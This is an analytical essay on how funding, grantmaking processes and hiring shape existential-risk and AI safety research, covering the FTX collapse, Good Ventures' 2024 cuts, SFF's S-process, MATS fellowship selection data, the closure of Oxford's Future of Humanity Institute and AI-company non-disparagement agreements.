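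FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and the Future Fund's staff resigned the same day. *FTX Collapse Imperils Philanthropic Research Funding* (Williams) reported at the time that FTX had lent more than half of its customers' deposits to a sister company. A summary by the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023) describes researchers who never received the money they had been promised and others who were trying to repay their grants before a court ordered them to.

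When FTX collapsed, at least 20 researchers at leading universities had grants of more than $100,000 each, and projects linked to universities had received more than $13 million in total, according to Reuters figures in CryptoRank's *Academic world in panic as collapse of FTX leaves grants in jeopardy*. One of those affected, Korbinian Kettnaker, had to give up his doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge. In PYMNTS's *FTX Collapse Robs Researchers of Funding*, he describes how surreal it was when distant world news became part of his own life.

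Open Philanthropy replaced some of the money. It invited applications from people working on AI, biosecurity or community building who had lost promised grants, and from people who wanted to set their grants aside for FTX's creditors. It spent $753,162 on helping individual grantees through career changes. That figure excludes its grants to affected organisations, which it lists separately without giving a total, so it means little that the figure is well under one per cent of what the Future Fund had given by June.

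At the same time, Open Philanthropy's *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* announced a temporary pause in most of its new longtermist funding, except for urgent requests. Researchers therefore lost one of their two biggest funders and, for a while, much of the new funding from the other. SFF's giving rose from $16 million in 2022 to $33 million in 2023, but the increase could have replaced only a small part of what the Future Fund had been spending.

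The collapse is a poor natural experiment for this reason, and also because it was a scandal. If fewer people published on pandemics in 2023, those who stopped might have run out of money, wanted nothing more to do with effective altruism, or been waiting for a decision from Open Philanthropy.

A better comparison would use the Future Fund's own files. Its open call for proposals drew more than 1,700 applications. Initial reviewers thought about a fifth deserved fairly close consideration, and the fund supported 18 per cent of those. A researcher could compare the later work of the roughly 60 successful applicants with that of the 280 or so near misses, or compare grantees who had received their money before 11 November with those still waiting for it. Nobody appears to have published either comparison, or any count of critical articles before and after the collapse.

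### Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of smaller causes and would not take on new ones for the time being. The cuts came to less than 5 per cent of its yearly grants and less than 10 per cent of any one area. It said its leaders had taken on too much, and stressed that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision.

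A small cut by the largest donor can be about as large as another funder's whole budget. If Open Philanthropy was giving about $750 million a year, nearly all of it from Good Ventures, a cut of just under 5 per cent could be as much as $37 million, which is close to everything SFF gave that year.

Good Ventures did not publish a list of the causes. People on the EA Forum worked out that they included wild animals, insects, shrimp and "digital minds", the question of whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. Some of those affected explained what had happened to them in the discussion *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*

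| Organisation or area | What it lost | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Shrimp Welfare Project | A donor that supplied 80 to 90 per cent of its money | The Navigation Fund, to the end of 2026 |
| Insect welfare at Rethink Priorities | Much of its support | The Navigation Fund, through 2026 |
| Digital minds at Rethink Priorities | Significant funding, on a staff member's rough estimate | Some money, with no long-term commitment |
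| Scientists studying insect sentience | Grants from Open Philanthropy | A new foundation, which had replaced only part |
| Leaf, which works with school pupils | Grants for community building, under a separate Open Philanthropy policy | None that its director knew of |

These accounts come from organisations that chose to answer, some of which were raising money at the time. Most concern animals, so they are only indirect evidence about existential-risk research. Still, they show how hard it can be to replace a dominant donor. Good Ventures hoped its withdrawal would lead to a wider base of donors, but the shrimp and insect projects mostly moved to another large donor, which promised a year or two of funding.

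Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, which worked more closely on existential risk, also lost funding. Its head, Oliver Habryka, argued with Moskovitz at length under *An update from Good Ventures*, the EA Forum post about the decision. Moskovitz wrote that each area he funded took attention and energy and caused him worry, on top of the money, and that he felt responsible for what grantees did. He said he could not get to know them all and no longer trusted Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to rely on its staff instead. Habryka replied that the decision was more about blacklisting certain methods, associations and conclusions than about cutting areas. He wanted to be judged on whether his work reduced the risk from AI, a goal they shared.

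Habryka also claimed that Open Philanthropy would no longer fund anyone even slightly right of centre in American politics. One reader flatly denied this, and another pointed to a 2021 grant to the American Conservative Union for work on criminal justice. That grant shows Open Philanthropy once funded conservatives, but it came three years before the change Habryka complained about. To test his claim, someone would need to know which conservative groups applied after June 2024 and were turned down.

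During the argument Moskovitz conceded that, going by Habryka's account of how other people felt, "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He said he had not intended it and promised to try to reduce it. Donors rarely concede this in public, but he was relying on Habryka's impression, and neither man had measured the effect. Some comments in the thread are evidence against a chilling effect. Habryka told his former funder that its grants as a whole were "quite bad for the world", and other readers criticised it more mildly. However, Habryka had already lost the money, so he had less reason to be careful than a grantee whose renewal was due soon.

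SFF later recommended $1.3 million for Lightcone in its 2025 round, including up to $500,000 that depended on gifts from other donors. In 2026 Habryka announced a new fund, Lightcone Commons. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists Moskovitz and Tallinn among the fund's first donors, so Moskovitz's quarrel with Habryka evidently did not end all cooperation between them.

### Dividing a budget among worldviews

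Open Philanthropy handles disagreement about values mainly through worldview diversification. It divides its budget among several sets of beliefs it finds plausible and spends each part on whatever does the most good according to the corresponding set.

Suppose a donor thinks there is a 50% chance that future people count as much as living people and a 50% chance that they hardly count at all. On the first view, a million dollars spent on preventing extinction saves 1,000 lives in expectation, and on the second it saves 10. The same million spent on malaria saves 200 lives on either view. The average for preventing extinction is 505, so a donor who follows the average spends everything on that, at least until the best projects have enough money. A donor who diversifies spends half on each. One reason to diversify is that the figure of 1,000 may be badly wrong. Another is a sense that one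 view should not determine all the spending merely because its numbers are bigger.

When Rethink Priorities announced a fund that compares projects across causes, it objected to setting each cause's budget before choosing projects. Under that approach, an excellent project can miss out on funding because the rest of its cause looks weak, and the split between causes can become outdated as the best projects in one area get fully funded.

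Worldview diversification also does little to resolve disagreements within a cause. It might protect malaria research from people who care mainly about the far future, but two researchers who both want to prevent extinction from AI, one by making models safer and the other by halting their development, compete for the same part of the budget. This division of the budget also lasts only as long as the donor accepts it. The case for studying digital minds was no weaker on its merits in July 2024 than in May, and Good Ventures wrote that its cuts did not reflect the value of the work.

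### Regranting

In regranting, a funder gives a budget to each of several people, who then award grants on their own judgement. The Future Fund ran the largest trial in the field. It recruited more than 100 regrantors, gave them between $100,000 and a few million dollars each, and set aside over $100 million in total. Regrantors recommended promising projects, and staff checked each recommendation, usually within 72 hours, mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and bad effects on the community. The fund paid regrantors for their work, and paid them more if it later supported a project they had discovered.

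One regrantor came across a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, and recommended paying him to work on biosecurity full time. The fund approved the grant within a day, and Leach turned down a law firm that was waiting for his answer.

By June 2022 regrantors had made 168 grants worth about $31 million. The fund judged that it would not otherwise have known about most of these projects, and that they were about as good as those it found in other ways. It preferred this method to the others it had tried. But it was evaluating its own method after a few months, and more than half of the regrantors had not yet made a grant.

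Regranting is supposed to let in ideas that the central staff would reject, as models of diverse search recommend. The fund's figures suggest that this happened only to a limited extent, and that the programme did much more to widen the search for projects than to spread control over the money. By value, about 80 per cent of the regrants were ones the staff would probably have been happy to make without deferring to anyone, leaving about $6 million for projects on which the regrantor's judgement made the difference. The staff chose 25 grants themselves, worth about $73 million, more than twice the regrantors' total.

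The fund had chosen some of the participants at random, partly to avoid disputes over who was included. This would have let it properly compare people who had a budget with similar people who didn't. The trial was due to run until the autumn, followed by a systematic review, but FTX went bankrupt in November. Manifund, a small platform founded in 2023, still uses regranting and made 234 grants in 2025.

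### The S-process

SFF uses the S-process to turn the conflicting opinions of several "recommenders" into grants. In a simple example of the basic problem, two recommenders score each of three projects out of ten, and each recommender can award one grant.

| Project | First recommender | Second recommender | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the two funders average their scores, C ranks highest, but if they take turns, one funds A, the other funds B, and C gets nothing even though both quite like it.

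Which rule is better depends on why the recommenders disagree. If their scores are two rough estimates of the same thing, the average is usually more accurate, and the best pair is C with either of the others, which scores 22 in total, compared with 20 for A and B. Taking turns makes more sense if each recommender knows something the other doesn't, or if the most valuable projects are often ones that most people dislike at first. But it doesn't protect against harm. If the second recommender thought A would do damage and scored it at −9, its average would fall to 0, but it would still be funded under taking turns.

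The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) leans towards letting its recommenders take turns. Its *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* says it would rather fund projects that at least one recommender is excited about than projects that all of them are excited about. The "S" stands for "simulation", according to *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*, because an app simulates the results of trusting different people with the money. Andrew Critch, Tallinn and Habryka developed the process. A round takes six to eight months.

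1. Applicants first ask for a speculation grant, a quick payment that also guarantees them a place in the round. Individuals chosen by Tallinn or an adviser to the fund decide who gets one.
2. Recommenders read the applications. For each one they enter how much good the first dollar would do and how fast the value of further dollars falls.
3. They discuss the applications with one another and adjust their figures.
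4. Tallinn enters similar figures for the recommenders, to show how much he values letting each of them direct the first dollar, and how quickly that value falls.
5. The app hands out the money in small amounts. Each amount goes to the recommender whom Tallinn most wants to trust with it at that point, and then to the project which that recommender values most.
6. Tallinn can change the results, and has the final say.

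How the money is divided depends largely on the falling values in the second step. Suppose a recommender with $500,000 values the first dollar to project A at 9 and the first dollar to project C at 6, and that both values drop by 1 for every $100,000. The first $300,000 goes to A, which lowers its value to 6. The two projects then split the rest equally, so A ends with $400,000 and C with $100,000. If another recommender has already given C $100,000, this recommender values the next dollar there at 5 and gives C $50,000.

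The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had twelve recommenders in its 2025 round. Six were on the Main Track, three on the Freedom Track looked especially for ways to prevent AI from concentrating power, and three on the Fairness Track focused on people whom AI might leave behind. SFF also added an artificial recommender that used the average of everyone's figures. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* gives the amounts from each source for 88 projects, including these five.

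| Project | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | 0 | 0 |
| PIBBSS, which studies intelligence in living and social systems | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | 0 | 0 |
| SecureBio | $754,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A responsible-AI laboratory at Cornell | 0 | 0 | $170,000 | 0 |
| FAR AI, a safety research group | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 |

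Of the 88 projects, 30 got their entire recommendation from one track, and only 31 got anything from the average. A fund that allocated all its money by the average would probably have supported a noticeably different set of projects.

However, the recommenders disagreed less than the figures suggest. A zero may mean that a track's recommenders thought little of a project, or that other people had already given it enough. Two of the six recommenders in the Main Track, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run MIRI, so they may have had to stand aside when it came up. That would help explain why MIRI received little from that track.

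The announcement also shows how much depends on the donor. SFF had expected the Freedom and Fairness Tracks to direct between $2 million and $4 million each, but the Freedom Track directed nearly $14 million and the Fairness Track $1.8 million. Two members of the Fairness Track, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Bálint Gyevnár, have studied the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. The process gave people from outside the safety camp substantial sums to award, but Tallinn decides how much he trusts each recommender, and nobody can outvote him.

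He also sets the philanthropic priorities for the round and helps to choose the people who award speculation grants. More than 95 per cent of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant, so most applicants who fail to get one never reach the recommenders. But SFF makes some effort to hear new opinions. It changes its recommenders from round to round, although at least three of those named in the *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* served again in 2025. For 2026 it added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, with $2 million to $4 million for each, to reach kinds of organisation it had rarely funded.

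### One large funder or several

The best argument for a dominant funder is that judging research is difficult and few people do it well. Coefficient Giving has about 70 staff working on AI safety, while no other funder in the bulletin has more than 13. A large staff can include specialists who read technical proposals closely and follow up on old grants. One organisation can also commit a large sum without waiting for partners, and it will not accidentally fund the same project twice. In November 2022, people who had lost their grants knew which funder to approach.

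Larger funders are not always faster. Habryka says that Open Philanthropy made him wait six months before refusing part of a request, while the Future Fund's regrantors could get a decision in days.

Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, argues for having several large funders. He expects people made rich by AI companies to have $37 billion or more to give away, and he would like some of it to go to rivals of Coefficient Giving. He acknowledges that he would benefit if donors took his advice, because he runs a firm that advises donors and manages a fund.

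He judges whether funding is too concentrated by asking whether anyone else could become a grantee's main supporter if the present one left. For many organisations, he thinks the answer is no. A single programme officer's questionable decision can then close a research group, and the whole field overlooks whatever the funder overlooks. He says he has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. Cremer and Kemp add that wealthy donors to the field often hold advisory positions too, so they may influence its research both as advisers and as funders.

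A dominant funder can also affect whether rivals appear. Habryka worked on Lightspeed Grants, which was meant to make giving easier for new donors. It handled $9.62 million of Tallinn's money in the second half of 2023, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. Habryka says he stopped largely because Open Philanthropy would no longer fund anything at Lightcone except LessWrong, and that Open Philanthropy staff had discouraged the work for years. Another reader thought it reasonable for Tallinn to pay, since he was using the service. Moskovitz was sorry to hear of the discouragement and said he wanted more funders too.

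The unilateralist's curse is a serious objection to having many funders, because a harmful project needs only one of them to approve it. Lewars replies that there would be fewer than fifteen large funders and that they could share information, but fifteen is still a lot. Suppose each funder decides independently, with a 10 per cent chance of wrongly backing a harmful project and a 30 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a good one.

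| Number of funders | Chance that someone backs the harmful project | Chance that everyone rejects the good one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 19% | 9% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.7% |
| 15 | 79% | Almost none |

Most of the benefit comes from adding the second and third funders, while the danger keeps growing as more are added. If the real numbers are roughly like these, the field would gain from having two or three large funders and might lose from having fifteen, unless they consulted one another about projects that could do serious harm. The benefit also depends on the funders thinking differently from one another. Lewars concedes that new foundations may hire people with the same views from the same small pool, which would make both the benefit and the danger smaller than in the table.

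One participant in the 2024 discussion raised a milder version of the objection, doubting that effective altruism could have both more funders and a better reputation, because a single careful funder can refuse to support things that would embarrass everyone. This assumes that the funder is right about what is embarrassing. Habryka thought that Moskovitz was wrong about this in the case of digital minds, and that an ethical movement ought to ask whether the minds it hopes to control can suffer.

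### Proposals that nobody submits

Grant records are good evidence of payments. They can show that one donor supplies most of the money, that a project lost its support in a certain month, or that three people in the Freedom Track directed nearly eight times as much money as three in the Fairness Track. They are much weaker evidence of influence, because a funder can shape research without rejecting any proposals. If researchers guess what a funder wants and propose only that, the records will show few refusals.

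A survey from outside the field suggests that grant records could miss much of funders' influence. Asparouhova, writing about science funding in general, cites a survey connected with Fast Grants, a programme of quick awards to scientists, in which 78 per cent of respondents said they would change their research "a lot" if they had permanent money with no conditions. A list of their grants would not have shown this. Existential-risk researchers might answer differently, and scientists can want to change course for reasons other than fear of funders, such as the cost of equipment.

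Criticism is even harder to trace. The Future Fund's $100,000 grant towards a prize for critical essays on effective altruism is on record. Cremer and Kemp say senior colleagues warned them that their paper could cost people funding, but grant records don't include such conversations. A funder could learn more through an anonymous survey, run by a third party, asking people who had considered applying what they would have proposed if they had not worried about the funder's response. It could also keep rejected proposals and let outsiders compare them with accepted ones, which would at least show whether critics who do apply fare worse than others with similar track records.

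## What career records show about hiring and training

Much of the money in the grant records pays for people's time, so those who hire also decide who takes part in the field's debates. Hiring records are patchy. Employers seldom publish whom they turned down, and most figures on trainees come from the programmes that trained them. MATS, a large AI safety fellowship programme, and FHI, the Oxford institute that closed in 2024, have left unusually full accounts.

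### Routes into the field

Most university researchers in the field hold fixed-term, grant-funded posts. FHI offered contracts of two or three years. According to the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), Oxford made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, so a short contract was the only way to part with someone who did not fit in. Sandberg guesses that FHI offered extensions to about 30 per cent of the people it hired. Short contracts let the institute take a chance on unusual candidates. They would also let a director remove a critic by not renewing their contract, although Sandberg lists intellectual honesty among the things FHI valued.

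An independent researcher lives on a grant for their own project. A funder's staff or a single regrantor decides whether to award it. The researcher then has no manager to agree with, but has to apply again when the money runs out. Not everyone can work this way. Ryan Kidd, a director of MATS, writes that many of the people it rejects are very capable and would do worse on their own.

Mentored fellowships are a common way into AI safety. The autumn 2026 round of MATS lasts ten weeks and pays $5,000 a month plus housing, meals and travel, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*. Mentors from AI companies and non-profits choose their fellows, and some fellows stay on for an extension. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), ERA in Cambridge and others run similar schemes, and XLab's summer fellowship in Chicago also lasts ten weeks, as Physics Today reports. Of 647 people who had been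 through MATS, GovAI, ERA or six other programmes, 139 had done more than one fellowship. Fellows who disagree with their mentor may be able to tolerate it for ten weeks, but they still need the mentor's reference afterwards.

Non-profit institutes can offer open-ended jobs, but only while their donors keep funding them. The head of a small institute often chooses the staff personally, and a researcher who falls out with the head has no other department to move to.

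AI companies pay well and own the computers that some experiments need. Their managers choose whom to hire, and for jobs that put safety research into products, they mainly choose engineers who already work at the company. This makes it hard to move into those jobs from a fellowship. Staff can argue with one another inside the company, but their contracts limit what they may say outside it. Government teams hire by civil-service rules, and officials can rarely criticise their own government's policy in public.

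Of these jobs, only a permanent university post is designed to protect open dissent, and Currie points out that very few British doctoral students ever get one.

### Tests, trials and references

In interviews in late 2025, twenty-three hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety described what held them back. Many had money to hire but too few senior people to supervise newcomers, so they wanted recruits who could work almost unaided from the start. They most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a strong recommendation from a colleague whose standards they knew. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because professors praise nearly all their students. Some wanted four-week work trials, which would let them try out many more people. Others thought even a three-month fellowship was too short to show whether someone could do research without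 close supervision.

About 2,200 people applied to the summer 2026 round of MATS, according to an unsigned analysis of the programme's application data (MATS, 2026). A language model screened the applications and then scored those that remained. On the main track, research skills made up half of the score, technical ability 35 per cent and soft skills 15 per cent. The top 600 or so could apply to particular mentors, who ranked the applicants they wanted, and about 120 people received offers.

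In most earlier rounds, each mentor had reviewed their own applicants from the start. Mentors who study the inner workings of AI models favour mathematics, while those who work on keeping AI systems under control favour software engineering and soft skills. A single central score is a compromise among these preferences, so a candidate who would be one mentor's first choice can rank 700th overall and never reach that mentor. SFF faced a similar choice between averaging its recommenders' scores and letting them take turns.

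MATS also used a commercial coding test, and the analyst compared applicants' scores with their later outcomes in three cohorts. A randomly chosen successful applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 70 to 78 per cent of the time. But among those admitted, scores had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings of their work. The analyst recommends dropping the test.

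That advice may be right, but the lack of correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Mentors rated only people who had been admitted, and applicants with poor coding scores were admitted only if they were unusually good at something else. Those other strengths can hide a real benefit of coding skill.

A writing test for policy applicants was even less informative. MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?* reports that among the 82 people who took it, a successful applicant outscored an unsuccessful one 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. With so few people, the true figure could be anywhere from 38 to 69 per cent. Everything in the applications combined accounted for 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in mentors' ratings in three successive cohorts. Applicants who narrowly missed a place in these rounds may well have been as good as some who got one.

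### The argument over value alignment

Many employers in the field also assess value alignment, here meaning how far a candidate shares the employer's aims and outlook. MATS lists "strong motivation to contribute to AI safety" among its primary requirements, while prior experience in AI safety is optional. Effective altruist organisations often ask for familiarity with the movement's ideas in their job advertisements.

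Hiring people who care about the mission helps partly because research is hard to supervise. A manager can check whether a payroll system works, but nobody will know for years whether a study of humanity's long-run priorities pointed in the right direction, so it helps if the manager can trust the researcher's motives. Sandberg extends the point to support staff, noting that FHI's best administrators understood what the institute was for and that most of them joined in its discussions and papers. He also warns that an organisation can lose its mission and keep using resources that others could use better. That seems more likely if it fills up with people who came mainly for the salary.

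Committed people will also accept worse terms. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 30 per cent of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. A programme that paid no stipend would save money but lose many of the other participants, presumably starting with those who had no savings.

In *Objections to Value-Alignment between Effective Altruists*, Cremer (of Cremer and Kemp), writing as CarlaZoeC, argues that strong value alignment does harm in the long run. She reasons that effective altruists are unsure about much of what makes the world better, so they are bound to make mistakes and need good ways of noticing them. Colleagues hired for sharing an outlook will tend to miss the same errors. Nesic Skuratova (2024), in *Hiring non-EA Talent*, makes the more practical objection that employers who ask candidates to show their commitment to effective altruism shrink a pool of talent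 that is already too small.

There is very little evidence on whether outside experts do better than insiders. One contributor to the forum discussion *EA organizations often underrate experience relative to “intelligence” and “value alignment”* wanted Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several of the movement's organisations, to hire more outside experts. To support this, they listed the charity's major problems and noted whether outside experts had helped. The experts had done better than insiders in some cases and no better in about as many. This is one person's tally, but the result disappointed them, which is some reason to believe it.

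Part of the disagreement comes from using one phrase for both commitment and opinion. A candidate can badly want to prevent extinction and still think the employer's approach is wrong. The 2026 MATS application form measured something closer to opinion. Applicants ranked AI risks and received a score from 0 to 100 for how well their order matched a reference order. According to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, 15.1 per cent of applicants in the highest-scoring fifth were ranked by at least one mentor, compared with 3.8 per cent in the lowest. Most of the difference arose before mentors saw the applications.

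An applicant could score low by knowing little about the subject, or by knowing it well and disagreeing with whoever wrote the reference order. A programme that screened strictly on this score would reject both kinds of applicant. MATS was less strict, since about 17 applicants from the lowest fifth still got onto a mentor's list. An internal memo argues for filtering more aggressively on commitment to the programme's mission.

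Applicants' references reflect the field's dependence on insiders. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* finds that mentors ranked 19.6 per cent of applicants who named a referee from an AI safety organisation and 7.2 per cent of those who did not. People with such a referee have often worked in the field already, so the gap partly reflects experience. Outsiders do get in, though, since about three quarters of the people mentors ranked had no such referee.

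MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* explains that mentors rate fellows on "mission alignment" as well as on skill, execution and knowledge of AI safety. A single overall impression accounts for 60 to 70 per cent of the variation in these ratings. A mentor who likes a fellow's work probably also rates the fellow's motives more highly, so a correlation between the two ratings would be little evidence that shared aims go with good research.

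### Where the trainees go

The outcome figures vary a good deal with the programme and with who did the counting.

| Group | Basis of the figure | Share working in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| MATS alumni from before winter 2023–24 | About 70 survey answers | 78% |
| MATS alumni up to 2025 | 123 survey answers, of which 106 could be matched to a cohort | 95% of the 106 |
| Everyone on an introductory AI safety course in 2022 | Public profiles of all 342 people, plus a survey | 36% |

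*Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports 446 fellows so far, so roughly 28 per cent of them answered the 2025 survey. The survey was voluntary, and people with good news are more likely to reply. The true share working in AI safety could be anywhere from about 23 per cent, if none of the other fellows do, to 99 per cent, if all of them do. Kidd's figure of 80 per cent for people who took part before 2025 is plausible, but it comes from a message asking for donations.

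The 2025 figures are also rough at best. MATS's table of results by cohort implies that 95 per cent of respondents were at an AI safety organisation and 81 per cent at a leading AI company, which is possible only if most people are counted in both categories. But the accompanying text puts the share at AI safety organisations at 50 to 80 per cent or more.

What counts as working in the field also matters. In the 2024 survey, one respondent (1.4 per cent) reported working on AI capabilities, which means helping to make AI more powerful. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* describes three such people, including two who answered too late to be counted in the statistics. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its abilities. Some people in the field would be glad to have a safety-minded engineer there, while others would say the fellowship had added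 to the danger. About 30 of the 647 alumni of nine fellowships work at leading AI companies outside the safety teams, according to a rough estimate.

The introductory course is the most informative of the three cases because its organisers recorded participants' work and career goals at the start. Of the 342 participants, 18 already worked in AI safety when they enrolled, and 123 did about two years later. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted such a career, and the other 20, or 6 per cent of the class, had not. The organisers believe that most of these 20 would be doing something else if they had not taken the course, and that it helped the other 85 find useful jobs sooner. The course may therefore have brought anywhere from a few people to 105 into the field.

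University programmes are less closely tied to the field. Physics Today reports that the first students on CSER's master's degree were going on to jobs in finance, the civil service and think tanks. They would count as losses in a table like the one above. But one CSER researcher has developed a bond index that helps large investors avoid fossil fuels or AI, and a graduate working in finance might be well placed to use it.

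### Comparing people on either side of the line

None of these figures shows how many people would have entered the field anyway. Applicants to MATS already want to work on AI safety, and mentors pick the ones who look most likely to succeed at it. Suppose 80 per cent of fellows are in the field three years later, but so are 65 per cent of equally strong applicants MATS rejected. The fellowship would then have made the difference for 15 of every 100 fellows. Kidd says he would prefer an independent analysis to an internal one.

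Such an analysis could compare the last person on each mentor's list to get an offer with the next one down. They should be very similar in ability and motivation, so a later difference between them would mostly be due to the fellowship. The cutoff on the central score would not work for this comparison. The applicants who came 600th and 601st are almost identical, but coming 600th barely improves a person's chance of an offer, because mentors ranked almost nobody from the bottom of the group that got through. In summer 2026, 63 applicants ended up on a waiting list.

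In a hypothetical fellowship round, 60 applicants score just above the admission cutoff and 60 just below. Three years later, 42 of the first group (70 per cent) and 33 of the second (55 per cent) work in AI safety. The estimated effect is 15 percentage points, but with groups this small the uncertainty ranges from about −2 to 32, so the fellowship might have had no effect. Pooling four rounds of the same size would narrow the range to between 6 and 24.

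People who reapply complicate this. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 applicants in the 2026 round, about a quarter of the total, had applied before. If a fifth of the people below the line get in later, the researcher should still count them as below it, because those who try again are probably the keenest. The 15-point difference then comes from an 80-point difference in the share who had the training, which implies that the training has an effect of about 19 points. The researcher would also have to trace people through public profiles, since few rejected applicants would fill in a survey. The result would apply only to borderline candidates, and the strongest fellows might have found good jobs without any help.

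A fellowship can also raise its own graduates' chances by lowering someone else's. When MATS alumni were asked in 2025 how the program had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Skills add to what the field can do, but a stronger CV may only win a fellow a job that an applicant below the admission cutoff would otherwise have got. Comparing the two would then show a benefit from the fellowship even though the field had gained nobody.

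Comparing the same two groups could also separate the effect of training on opinions from the effect of selection. MATS could ask both groups to rank AI risks again after two years and check whether the fellows had moved closer to the reference order than the people who just missed out. Nobody appears to have published either comparison.

### The closure of FHI

Donors paid for FHI's research, while the Faculty of Philosophy controlled its hiring. This mattered less when the institute was small. In its first years it employed only three researchers besides Bostrom, and members of the faculty sat on the panels that appointed them. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave £13.3 million, part of what was then the largest donation in the faculty's history. Just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff, and most of its researchers were not philosophers.

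Sandberg writes that the rules made it nearly impossible to appoint senior people from other disciplines, or anybody without a conventional academic record, and that this sometimes stopped FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups. In 2020 the faculty froze hiring and fundraising. Much of the £13.3 million remained unspent while researchers left, and by June 2022 the institute had shrunk back to its 2017 size. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

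Sandberg describes FHI's last years as a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Getting one small grant into FHI's account took 308 emails, after both the funder and the university had approved it. He admits that his history is not impartial, and he also faults FHI for putting too little effort into its relations with the faculty, misjudging several times how its messages would sound to the rest of the university, and handling its growth badly.

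Oxford said in a statement printed by the Oxford Times that it regularly considers the best structures for research and that "after such consideration, the decision was made to close" FHI. The statement acknowledges FHI's contribution to the field but gives no reason for the closure. Bostrom told Ough that the university's stated reason was a lack of capacity to manage FHI.

Ough's reporting makes the faculty's position easier to understand. ÓhÉigeartaigh, who used to work at FHI, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". For example, staff travelled without risk assessments and left the faculty to pay for a visitor's phone card. A former assistant director said that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor to give it more autonomy,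 which was poorly received. A university loses some of the independence that makes its posts worth having if it lets a donor bargain over how it runs its departments.

Open criticism inside FHI also had a downside. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led its two-year programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 and shared his resignation letter with colleagues. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Someone else passed the letter on to the faculty, and Bostrom thinks this set the institute back by about a year. In 2023 the university suspended Bostrom for some months while it investigated a 1996 email containing racist remarks he had made. It concluded that he did not hold racist views and, by his account, told him that the email had played no part in FHI's closure.

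Two sister organisations fared better. GovAI began as a team inside FHI and left the university in 2021 to escape the same restrictions. The Global Priorities Institute, whose work was more like ordinary academic philosophy, stayed in the faculty and was still open when Ough wrote in November 2024. An institute could therefore survive under the rules, but they were poorly suited to one that wanted to hire quickly and from any discipline.

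### Promises not to criticise

Some AI companies' contracts have restricted what people can say even after they leave. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from ever criticising the company or revealing that they had signed. People who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the two opponents in Boeree's anti-debate, refused to sign.

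These agreements also mean that when a safety researcher leaves a company without comment, outsiders cannot tell whether the researcher was content or had signed one.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's shares, and within days it released most former employees from the promise. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking the companies to give up such agreements and let staff publicly raise concerns about risk. In July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

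Since January 2026, a California law has also barred developers of the most powerful AI models from using contracts to stop certain safety staff from reporting catastrophic dangers to authorities, such as the state's attorney general, or to managers who can act on them. The law does not cover publishing a critical essay on a site such as LessWrong.

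## What surveys and interviews report

Nobody can tell what researchers think from their silence, so several people have asked them. Their surveys address three things that are easy to confuse: whether people disagree, whether they know what others believe, and whether they feel free to say what they think. In an institute of ten, six people might think the main project is misguided while each believes they are the only one. A survey of opinions would find a majority against the project, and a survey of what people expect their colleagues to think would find that nobody knows about that majority. Neither would show whether the six kept quiet out of fear or because the subject never came up.

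### Where AI experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked AI experts about their objections to work on AI safety. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He had 111 respondents and estimates the response rate at 10 per cent. Most of the safety researchers among them came from ERA, the Cambridge fellowship he was working on at the time. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives five of them, in which AGI means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

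| Statement | Share of all who agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
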